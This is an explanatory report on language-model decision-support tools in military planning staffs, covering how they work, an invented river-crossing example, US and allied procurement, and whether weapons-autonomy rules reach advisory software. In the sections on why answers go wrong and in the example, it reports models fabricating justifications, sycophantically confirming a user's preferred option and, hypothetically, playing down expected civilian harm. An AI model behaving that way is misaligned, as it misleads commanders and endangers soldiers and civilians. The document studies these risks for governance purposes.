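# Governing language-model decision support in military planning and command staffs

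## How language models are used in a military headquarters

In a military headquarters, a staff of officers gathers information, writes plans and follows operations for the commander. They help the commander decide what to do and turn the decision into orders. Since about 2023, armed forces have been giving staffs tools that run on language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on large amounts of text, and the models produce text in reply to a request. The tools summarise intelligence, draft parts of plans and propose courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out a mission, worked out in enough detail for the staff to compare them. Such tools are decision-support systems, which give a human decision-maker information, forecasts or recommendations but do not carry out the decision.

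### The staff and its planning process

Staffs are divided into sections, including personnel, intelligence, operations and supply. Each section keeps an estimate, a running judgement of the situation in its field and of what the force can and cannot do there. The supply section might estimate that fuel will last two days at the present rate of use. Only the commander makes decisions, but bases them mostly on material the staff has prepared.

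US headquarters that direct more than one service follow the seven-step joint planning process. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, wargames them, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one and writes the plan or order. The Army uses a nearly identical process for its own units. Both processes come from doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate. Teaching texts such as the US Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) supplement doctrine but do not replace it. Much of the appeal of software that can draft text is that the full process is slow and small staffs struggle with it.

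### How the tools are built

The bottom layer is a general-purpose model. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text from the text before it, then train it further on judgements of its answers. The model has learned from a good deal of published doctrine, but normally not from classified plans or anything written after its training ended.

Builders fill the gap with retrieval. Software splits a library of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an officer types a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. This changes the text the model receives but not the model itself, so the model cannot use a report that the search misses.

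*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early example, Hermes, which was tried at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. A volunteer team from Scale AI, the contractor where Tadross worked, loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic writing on deterrence. Jensen and Tadross wanted a second version on a classified network, holding the full inventory of US plans, because planners often write those plans in isolation from one another. Search on such a network must return only what each user is cleared to read, so two officers with different clearances could get different answers to the same question.

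Many newer tools add agents, which are language models set up to carry out a task in several steps using other software. If an officer asks how long a column of tanks needs to reach a river, an agent can send the question to a route-planning program and put the result in its reply. In 2023, Jensen and Tadross found Hermes outstanding on questions about doctrine but noted that language models tended to struggle with distances and counting. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a figure from map software still has the advantage that an officer can rerun the calculation. Agents can also take over more than arithmetic. An article in Military Strategy Magazine uses the term "agentic staff processing" for arrangements in which machines make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective. It cautions that language models alone may not yet suit the art of planning, as distinct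 from its science.

The officer sees little of this machinery. NDTV, citing a report by the magazine WIRED, describes demonstrations by the US software company Palantir in which an analyst uses a chat window connected to military data. An alert flags unusual enemy activity, the analyst asks what unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion based on the pattern of equipment. The analyst can then send a drone for more pictures or ask for courses of action. A well-designed screen links each statement to its source, but it usually doesn't show the passages the search left out.

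### Why the answers can be wrong

Language models are trained to continue text plausibly. They are often right because true statements are usually plausible, but when neither the training text nor the retrieved passages cover a question, the model still produces an answer that reads just like its others. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that language models can also fabricate justifications for a wrong answer, making users more likely to accept it. Retrieval helps, but the retrieved passage may be out of date, or the model may merge two reports or omit the word that marked one of them as uncertain.

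The same question can also produce different answers. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software commonly draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. One different word early on can lead to a different paragraph. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a model update, a new document in the library or a slight rewording of the question will still change the answer. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, saw this variation when they asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents would benefit from summarising. It listed manuals, operational reports and briefings. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list also included after-action reviews and virtual-reality simulations. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo,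 a model that is now well out of date. The difference had no consequences in this case, but it would matter more in a list of places to cross a river.

Language models also tend to agree too readily with the user, which is called sycophancy. Developers refine models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a tool that plays down the expected harm to civilians when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They infer this risk from laboratory findings and do not claim that anyone has recorded it in a headquarters. When Johansson and Riihonen of Tampere University questioned Copilot, it at first recommended language models for wargames and logistics, but after sceptical follow-up questions its answers dwelt on the models' limits. The change may have been a correction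 or deference to the questioner, and sycophancy is hard to spot because the text would look the same either way.

### A river crossing, step by step

The following example, including its errors, is invented. A US Army brigade of about 4,000 soldiers must get its tanks across a river by dawn on Thursday and hold the high ground beyond.

On Monday evening, the brigade receives an order from division, the next headquarters up, with 200 pages of annexes. The operations officer asks the tool for a two-page summary. Language models do this kind of work best. Johansson and Riihonen had Copilot condense a handbook and a mission report, and judged that it did both well. But this summary omits division's request, made in one sentence of an annex, that the brigade keep the town's road bridge intact for relief convoys. The staff reads the summary first, so the tool has already influenced the choice of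 plan before anyone has proposed one.

The next step is mission analysis, in which the staff works out which tasks the order implies, which facts it has and what it must assume, and each section writes its estimate. A model can draft the estimates and list implied tasks, such as bringing up bridging equipment or laying smoke. Instructors at the Marine Command and Staff College, writing in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, found models most obviously valuable for divergent thinking, the search for new ideas before anyone sorts them, which they saw most clearly in mission analysis. Mistakes at this step also have the widest effect, because every later step builds on its results. In the example, an engineer's report from April describes a ford south of the town as "probably passable to tanks in dry weather", but the draft estimate shortens this to "passable to tanks", presenting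 an assumption as a fact.

Suppose a planner developing courses of action asks the tool for three options that meet the Thursday deadline. It suggests seizing the road bridge in the town, driving the tanks through the ford at night, or building a floating bridge at a bend to the north while a small force feints towards the town. It does not suggest borrowing a neighbouring brigade's bridge and arriving on Friday, because the request ruled that out. A commander might well have asked division for the extra day. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this effect when they write that such tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Human staffs have always narrowed the options too. A tool that drafts an option in a minute could widen the range if the planner asked for ten options, or asked what was wrong with the first three.

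In the wargame, the staff plays each option against the enemy in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, and the model can play the enemy. The Marine students used Hermes similarly, asking how a given country employs its diesel submarines so they could work out what an adversary might do. In the river example, the model's enemy follows doctrine and sends its reserve to the town, so the ford looks safe, but the real enemy commander may have mined it. Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as a given weapon's effect on a given target, from predictions about human beings, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. They add that few tactical or operational models of human behavior have ever been adequately validated, a problem far older than language models. Militaries still use such models to structure decisions and challenge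 assumptions. The brigade can use a simulated enemy for the same purposes, but not to establish that the ford is safe.

The staff usually compares options in a table. It picks criteria, scores each option against them and may give some criteria more weight. Here the tool has filled in the scores, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Option | Speed | Protection of the force | Simplicity | Total, equal weights | Total, speed counted twice |
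|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town bridge | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Ford | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Floating bridge | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 14 |

With equal weights, the floating bridge wins. If the tool suggests counting speed twice because the order stresses the deadline, the ford wins, although no score has changed. The suggestion is reasonable, but it determines the recommendation and is easy to overlook on a crowded slide.

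At the approval briefing, the commander sees three options and a recommendation for the ford, and may accept it, change it or send the staff back to work. The slide omits the engineer's "probably" and the Friday option. If the commander says the ford looks right but wants a last check, and a tired captain types "confirm that the ford is the best option", the model may also be sycophantic and agree because the prompt invites it to.

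Writing the order is the last step, and a model can turn the approved option into the standard format in minutes. An error at this stage, such as a wrong time or grid reference, goes directly to the units, but it does not affect the choice of option, which has already been made.

### Planning aid, targeting aid and weapon

The river-crossing tool is a planning aid, which helps a staff work out how a force should carry out its mission. A targeting aid helps people find, identify and rank targets and choose the means to strike them. A weapon with autonomous functions can select and attack a target without further human action once someone has activated it. One example is a munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons with autonomous functions but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways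 point out, does not cover software that only advises.

A planning aid is easy to distinguish from a weapon but hard to distinguish from a targeting aid, because one product can be both, depending on what the officer types. For example, a brigade's plan to cross a river at a ford works only if enemy artillery cannot shell the crossing. The operations officer asks, in the same chat window used for planning, which guns can reach the ford, and the tool marks four suspected positions. The officer then asks how to deal with them, and the tool returns a ranked list with a weapon assigned to each position. The officer is now using the planning aid for targeting, without having changed software or logged in again. A mistake about the ford would mostly have harmed the brigade itself, through lost time, vehicles and soldiers, whereas a mistake in the target list could kill people living beside a barn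 misidentified as an artillery position.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the same sequence in their own example. Analysts receive a ranked target list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, pick a target and ask for strike options. The target then prepares to move, and they ask again for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already in place. The new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius, and the officers, including a military lawyer, must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape. The "courses of action" in the Palantir demonstrations likewise include an airstrike and long-range artillery, so the planners' term covers strikes as well as plans for moving a brigade.

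Real products also combine these functions. Probasco and colleagues surveyed mostly American tools and found that developers often advertise a single system for battlefield awareness, planning and prediction, though narrower tools exist. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, describes a military system in which Anthropic's Claude sped up target analysis, generated other intelligence and simulated battlefield scenarios. The model can be changed without replacing the whole system. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, quotes Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact.

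In the river example, the brigade commander made the decision and could have made a different one. Whether that freedom meant much depends on three questions. The first is which rules apply to software that advises but never fires, especially when the staff uses the same chat window for both planning and targeting. The second is what someone must test before a staff relies on the software, given that its answers vary and nobody can check a forecast of the enemy in advance. The third is whether human review works, which in this case depends on whether anyone on the staff would have opened the engineer's April report late on Wednesday night and read the word "probably".

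## Which planning tools defence agencies have bought

In August 2024 the Pentagon asked industry for a tool close to the invented one the brigade uses in the river example. The Defense Innovation Unit, an office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, wanted software that could process large volumes of material, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action against a likely enemy and compare their risks. That request led to Thunderforge, the clearest case of a US purchase made for planners. Most of the other language-model software that staff officers use began as either a targeting system that was gradually expanded or a chatbot for the whole workforce.

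Solicitations, contract announcements, budget memos and user counts are good evidence of what officials wanted, the most they agreed to pay and who can log in. They are poor evidence of how officers use the tools and no evidence of whether the tools improve plans.

### Thunderforge

Planning a large operation requires data on unit readiness, ammunition stocks, port capacity and the loads that bridges can carry. Much of this data sits in old, incompatible computer systems, and Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that collecting it takes hundreds of hours. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) favoured companies with staff cleared for top-secret material and software already running at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's rating for cloud systems that hold secret information. It also wanted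 officers to be able to review, change and compare the software's outputs.

In March 2025 the unit chose Scale AI, the contractor whose volunteers had worked on Hermes, to lead the project. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, builds Scale's language-model capability into its own modelling and simulation software, and Microsoft supplies further language models. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists their planned uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. These decisions are made several levels above a brigade and concern which forces go where over a period of months.

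The unit did not disclose the price, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School studied US military contracts for generative AI, but could only infer from the size of the companies involved that large awards might follow.

Indo-Pacific Command tried the software within months. In its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, the command's headquarters plays against a simulated enemy while its subordinate staffs work towards certification as ready for combat. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements, said in May that the second half of the exercise would combine already available reasoning models with Thunderforge's agents and simulations, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). "We're using it now for courses-of-action assessment," he said of the language model.

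According to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several agents criticise a war plan at once, each from the perspective of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners may have overlooked. The command tested some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage. Criticising a plan is a narrower task than drafting one. In the river example, such agents would have criticised the ford option instead of proposing it, and one might have raised the possibility of mines.

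The latest public evidence is a Scale AI advertisement from autumn 2026, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which offers planning staffs "real-world results" from both commands. It still calls Thunderforge a Defense Innovation Unit project and mentions no production contract. The record therefore supports the claim that two commands have tried a prototype, but not that either now uses it to plan its campaigns.

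### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System, now used in military headquarters, grew out of targeting work. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out objects in surveillance footage that analysts would otherwise watch for hours. Palantir's product now puts many data feeds on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract of May 2024 would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The contract had a ceiling of $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised that to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The government places orders over time and may never reach the ceiling, so the figure is a better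 guide to expected demand than to spending.

By March 2026, every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The war against Iran took place between those dates.

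It is hard to tell how many of those people use it for planning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the software in March 2026. A user clicks on an object, and the software turns it into a detection and moves it into a workflow. The system then proposes courses of action, which here again means ways to strike the object, a much narrower function than a planner might expect from reading "course-of-action generation" on a contract summary.

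The system has since spread beyond strikes. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the department was very good at tactical uses but not yet at using its data to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days, which is much closer to what a planning staff does. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that decision-support systems could help with almost any staff process that draws on large amounts of mixed data, but finds public discussion of such uses mostly vague. The 100,000 users include both people who build target lists and people who track spare parts, and no breakdown has been published.

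Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Palantir's system had integrated Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since replaced while keeping its contract with Palantir.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls this as permanent a position as a Pentagon programme can have. A former senior defence official told the same outlet that Palantir could be locked in for a decade if Maven becomes the main command-and-control platform. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper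 still described the change as ordered rather than finished. Feinberg had already directed funding to Palantir by then, as *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) reported in August.

DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether the transition might disrupt their work. Most referred the question to the Pentagon or had little to add, and the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. Transportation Command called Maven one of several tools it uses to streamline decisions and said it had no concerns.

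NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. In its announcement the following month, NATO listed planning, intelligence and targeting among the uses, and language models among the techniques. It also said that the purchase had taken six months from stating the requirement, which is very fast by its standards. It did not publish the price.

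### Agents for commanders

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 set out seven "pace-setting" projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, so the phrase covers nearly everything a headquarters does, on timescales from minutes to years. The strategy does not specify what an agent should do for a campaign planner, but each project had to give its intended users a first demonstration within six months.

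The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes a later tool, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders a set of options "within seconds". Suppliers include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents. The partners are European Command, Southern Command and Pacific Command (formerly Indo-Pacific Command). The department states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It promises rigorous testing but does not describe any, and it gives no contract value or classification level.

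Campaign planning does not appear in that announcement, although the Pentagon's AI office still uses the January wording in its Department of War list of projects. On 28 June, Tucker (2026) described the tool as a source of target options in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* and noted continuing concern about how the Pentagon will govern such agents. Two of the three commands are also Thunderforge's first customers. A planner at European Command could therefore have two tools from different suppliers, one that criticises a plan over days and another that offers options in seconds. The announcements do not explain how the two would work together.

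### General assistants that staffs also use for planning

At least one of the headquarters concerned was already using a language model before any of these contracts produced a working planning tool. In February 2025, a month before the Thunderforge award, Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command told a conference, "We are an AI-enabled headquarters now". He said that the model was helping commanders make decisions and that the command was extending its use across the headquarters. Defense One's account does not name the product. The Army's chief information officer had also advised commanders in June 2024 to promote generative AI for appropriate uses.

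The Pentagon has since made such access routine through GenAI.mil, a web portal it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A dispute over contract terms had kept Anthropic's Claude out.

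All three products have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The portal was therefore still well short of the January strategy's aim of models "at all classification levels". This restricts its use for planning, because real operations plans are usually classified. Even so, Vincent lists planning first among the document-heavy work that ChatGPT is there to support, ahead of policy, logistics and administration. An officer in the river example could not paste division's secret order into the portal, but could ask how a brigade usually crosses a defended river, get an outline with three options, and retype it on the classified network. The plan would then have begun with a language model even though no one had decided to buy a planning system.

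Officers could take this route, but a user count does not measure how often they do. The count of 1.7 million does not distinguish between someone who tried the portal once and someone who uses it daily, or between using it for a travel form and using it for a concept of operations. Officials also have a reason to want the number to rise, because the January strategy makes usage one of the measures used to decide which AI projects get money.

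Staffs can also have tools built on site. During the Iran war, technical experts working beside operators at Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Some of these apps may well count as planning software, since moving forces and supplies is a large part of any campaign plan, but such prototypes don't necessarily get their own contract announcements.

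Donovan, another Scale AI product, falls between a general chatbot and Thunderforge. The company describes it as a decision-making platform for defence and intelligence users, and sells it under an agreement whose ceiling rose from $100 million in September 2025 to $500 million in May 2026. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) links the agreement to decision support in military planning and operations, but the agreement also covers image recognition and data labelling, so its ceiling doesn't show how much was spent on planning.

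| Purchase | Supplier | Public ceiling | Information handled | Reach | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Scale AI, Anduril, Microsoft | Undisclosed | Several classification levels | Two commands at first | Prototype; supplier advertising results in autumn 2026 |
| Maven Smart System, US | Palantir | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | Includes classified | Over 100,000 users | Becoming a programme of record in September 2026 |
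| Maven Smart System, NATO | Palantir | Undisclosed | Not itemised | Allied Command Operations | Bought in March 2025 |
| Agent Network | Palantir, Lumbra | Not stated | Not stated | Three commands | Launched by June 2026 |
| GenAI.mil | Google, OpenAI, Starshield AI | Not stated | Sensitive unclassified | Almost 1.7 million users | Three model families since August 2026 |
| Scale AI agreement, including Donovan | Scale AI | $500 million | Unclassified to top secret | Any Pentagon component | Open to orders |

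### The buying routes

Most US government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies advertise, compete, price and sign contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit instead bought Thunderforge through a prototype agreement, known legally as an "other transaction". Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency, states in a request for an unrelated space project that such an agreement is not subject to the regulation or its supplements.

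One way these agreements can meet the law's conditions is for a company that does not usually work for the Pentagon to make a significant contribution. According to the Defense Innovation Unit, an agreement also qualifies if every participant is such a company or a small business, or if sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. The unit also runs its own competition through a standing solicitation. A company sends a short written brief and, if officials like it, gives a pitch. Only companies that do well at both may be invited to write a full proposal. Losing bidders have much less scope to protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, than they would over an ordinary contract.

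If a competitively chosen prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without another competition. The Thunderforge solicitation stated that this later contract might be "significantly larger" than the prototype and open to other parts of the department. The main competition therefore takes place before anyone knows how well the software works. A successful prototype should then be the main check on quality, but the strength of that check depends on how officials define success. The public Thunderforge documents describe functions but don't specify how good a draft plan has to be.

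Scale AI's $500 million agreement is already at the production stage. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) describes how it works from the supplier's side. Any part of the Pentagon can send money to a central contracting office and order any Scale product at prices fixed in advance, without a new competition. The Pentagon's AI office pays part of the bill. The products run on the department's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. A command that liked Thunderforge might be able to order something similar this way, and there would then be no separate production award for Thunderforge. The absence of such an award is therefore weak evidence that the project has stalled.

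An enterprise licence covers a whole organisation, so a new headquarters needs an order or a login rather than its own contract. Feinberg's memo moves Maven's contracts into an agreement that the Army signed with Palantir in 2025, which has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. Individual staffs buy nothing to use GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's AI office had brought in the leading model developers in mid-2025 through prototype agreements of up to $200 million each. Any review of price and terms took place centrally, and the reviewers probably had office work in mind as much as war plans.

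Software bought through any of these routes still needs security approval before it runs on a government network, although the January strategy calls for departments to accept one another's approvals quickly. The strategy also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law, and it lists testing, security approval and contracting among the things that slow AI down. It calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A headquarters that tries out a model in the spring may therefore be using a different one by the summer, without a new purchase. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by Courtney, a Navy officer, discusses the strategy's demand for wartime speed alongside binding provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which the board cannot waive because they are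 in statute.

Making Maven a programme of record restores some of the steps that were skipped. Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for the system. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher cited earlier, told DefenseScoop that it also prompts the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which had lagged. She thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and worried that the new status might stifle the innovation that made it popular. By the time these standards were due to apply, Maven already had a large user base and had been used in a war.

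### Purchases outside the United States

Britain has also bought from Palantir. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with the company, worth up to £750 million over five years, to speed up decision-making, military planning and targeting. It then awarded Palantir a three-year contract of about £240 million without a competition. As with Maven, the published terms group planning with many other functions.

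France's approach is closer to GenAI.mil. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the French model developer, that gives all the services access to Mistral's models and software. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so this one shows that the services have access and that the ministry prefers a national supplier, but not that any French staff plans operations with a language model.

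Germany's best-known purchases are less closely related to planning. Uranos KI, which the Bundeswehr ordered for its new brigade in Lithuania, uses AI to combine sensor data and monitor the ground in front of the force. GhostPlay, a research project led by the armed forces' university in Hamburg, is closer to wargaming. It sets simulated forces against each other to find new tactics, but it uses agents trained in simulation rather than language models that draft staff papers.

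China publishes some of its military purchasing records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were prominent among the winners, alongside many younger private firms. A report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, summarised in Defense One's account of Pacific Sentry, found Chinese companies developing AI for decision-making and combat simulation, some of which had already sold to the People's Liberation Army. The army does not publish its most sensitive contracts, so the notices probably understate its work on command software. A notice that names a winner and a subject also does not show whether the company delivered anything that a Chinese staff would trust.

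## Whether human-control rules for weapons cover advisory software

Most government rules on human control of force are written for weapons, and few of the tools in those purchase records are weapons. The main US rule, Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapon systems, so it clearly doesn't cover a tool that drafts a plan for crossing a river. A tool that ranks targets is a harder case, because the directive covers ranking inside a weapon system but, on the usual reading, not the same function in separate software. The law of war applies in all these cases, but it binds the officers who use the software and sets no standard for the software itself.

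### Human control and human judgment

Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013, when it called for human control over every individual attack. From 2014, diplomats discussed it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require the people using force to understand the system and the situation, have enough time to decide, and be able to intervene. They also require someone to be accountable for the result.

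Advisory software meets some of these components more easily than others. The ability to intervene takes almost no effort to provide, since nothing happens until the commander gives an order. Responsibility is also easy to assign on paper, because the order carries the commander's name. Understanding and time are harder to ensure. In the river example, the commander never learned of the engineer's doubt about the ford, and the staff had little time to look for it. The tool would still have passed a check limited to whether a human could say no.

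The US phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is slightly older than the campaigners'. The Pentagon adopted it in the first version of Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. US diplomats later defended it in Geneva, arguing that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation, and that control over a machine is different from judgment about force. A soldier who aims a rifle by hand has full control of it but may still shoot the wrong person, and a self-steering missile may carry out a commander's intention more accurately.

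The US standard requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, but not manual control of it, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). For example, a person might assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

On that reading, "judgment" describes staff work better than "control" does. A planning staff answers the questions of how, when, where and why, and a course-of-action generator affects all of those answers. But the US wording is vague. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. One commander might think ten seconds with a target list is appropriate while another might want an hour, and both could claim to comply. Britain's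 phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is similarly open to interpretation.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the most recent public version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. Under its definitions, a circling munition that attacks a radar by itself is an autonomous weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

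Both types must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Both must also undergo realistic testing against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt for new instructions. Developers must also test later changes to make sure critical safety features still work. In a comparable test of a course-of-action generator, an opposing staff might plant false reports to see whether the tool's plans still made sense. The directive does not require such a test because it does not apply to the generator.

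Its design rules would also have helped the brigade. They require data sources to be transparent and auditable to the relevant personnel, and the interface to be easy for trained operators to understand. A planning tool that met these requirements would have let the staff trace "passable to tanks" back to the engineer's report.

Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, nor do some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence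 authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

The testing rules apply to weapons however they are bought, including through fast purchases, and "fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use. If Thunderforge were a weapon system, its prototype agreement would not exempt it from these rules.

Thunderforge is not a weapon system, however, and the directive "does not apply" to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that software which supplies an artillery battery with targets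 is related equipment, but the battery can fire without it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways treat the exclusion as settled, even for software that generates target recommendations, and the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly adopted the wider reading.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise targets already selected, provided the operator still decides what to engage. A target-ranking tool does these things too, so whether the directive covers it depends on whether the function belongs to a weapon system, even if the officer would see the same list either way.

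| Requirement in Directive 3000.09 | Course-of-action generator | Separate target-ranking software | Ranking built into a semi-autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment | Does not apply | Does not apply, on the usual reading | Applies |
| Realistic testing against an adapting enemy | Does not apply | Does not apply, on the usual reading | Applies |
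| Understandable interface and auditable data | Does not apply | Does not apply, on the usual reading | Applies |
| Legal review of the weapon system | Does not apply | Does not apply, on the usual reading | Applies |
| Senior approval before development and fielding | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |

Even if the Pentagon decided that separate ranking software was part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, the software would need testing and legal review but not senior approval.

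The directive's concept of failure also fits advisory software poorly. Much of the testing and design it requires is meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", in which a weapon strikes something the commander or operator did not intend to target, or causes unacceptable harm around it. This assumes that the human's intention was sound and the machine departed from it. Advisory software can fail earlier, by giving the human a mistaken intention. If a tool marks a barn as an artillery position and the commander orders a strike on those coordinates, the missile may do exactly what the commander intended even though the target was misidentified.

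### The rules that do reach staff software

The law of war applies to an attack whatever software the staff used to prepare it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

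In the river example, these duties begin to matter when the operations officer asks how to deal with the four suspected guns. The ranked list gives the staff a reason to look at each position, but whether they may rely on the list alone depends on what other checks were feasible in the time available. The law regulates the choice of crossing much less, since a mistake there mostly endangers the brigade's own soldiers.

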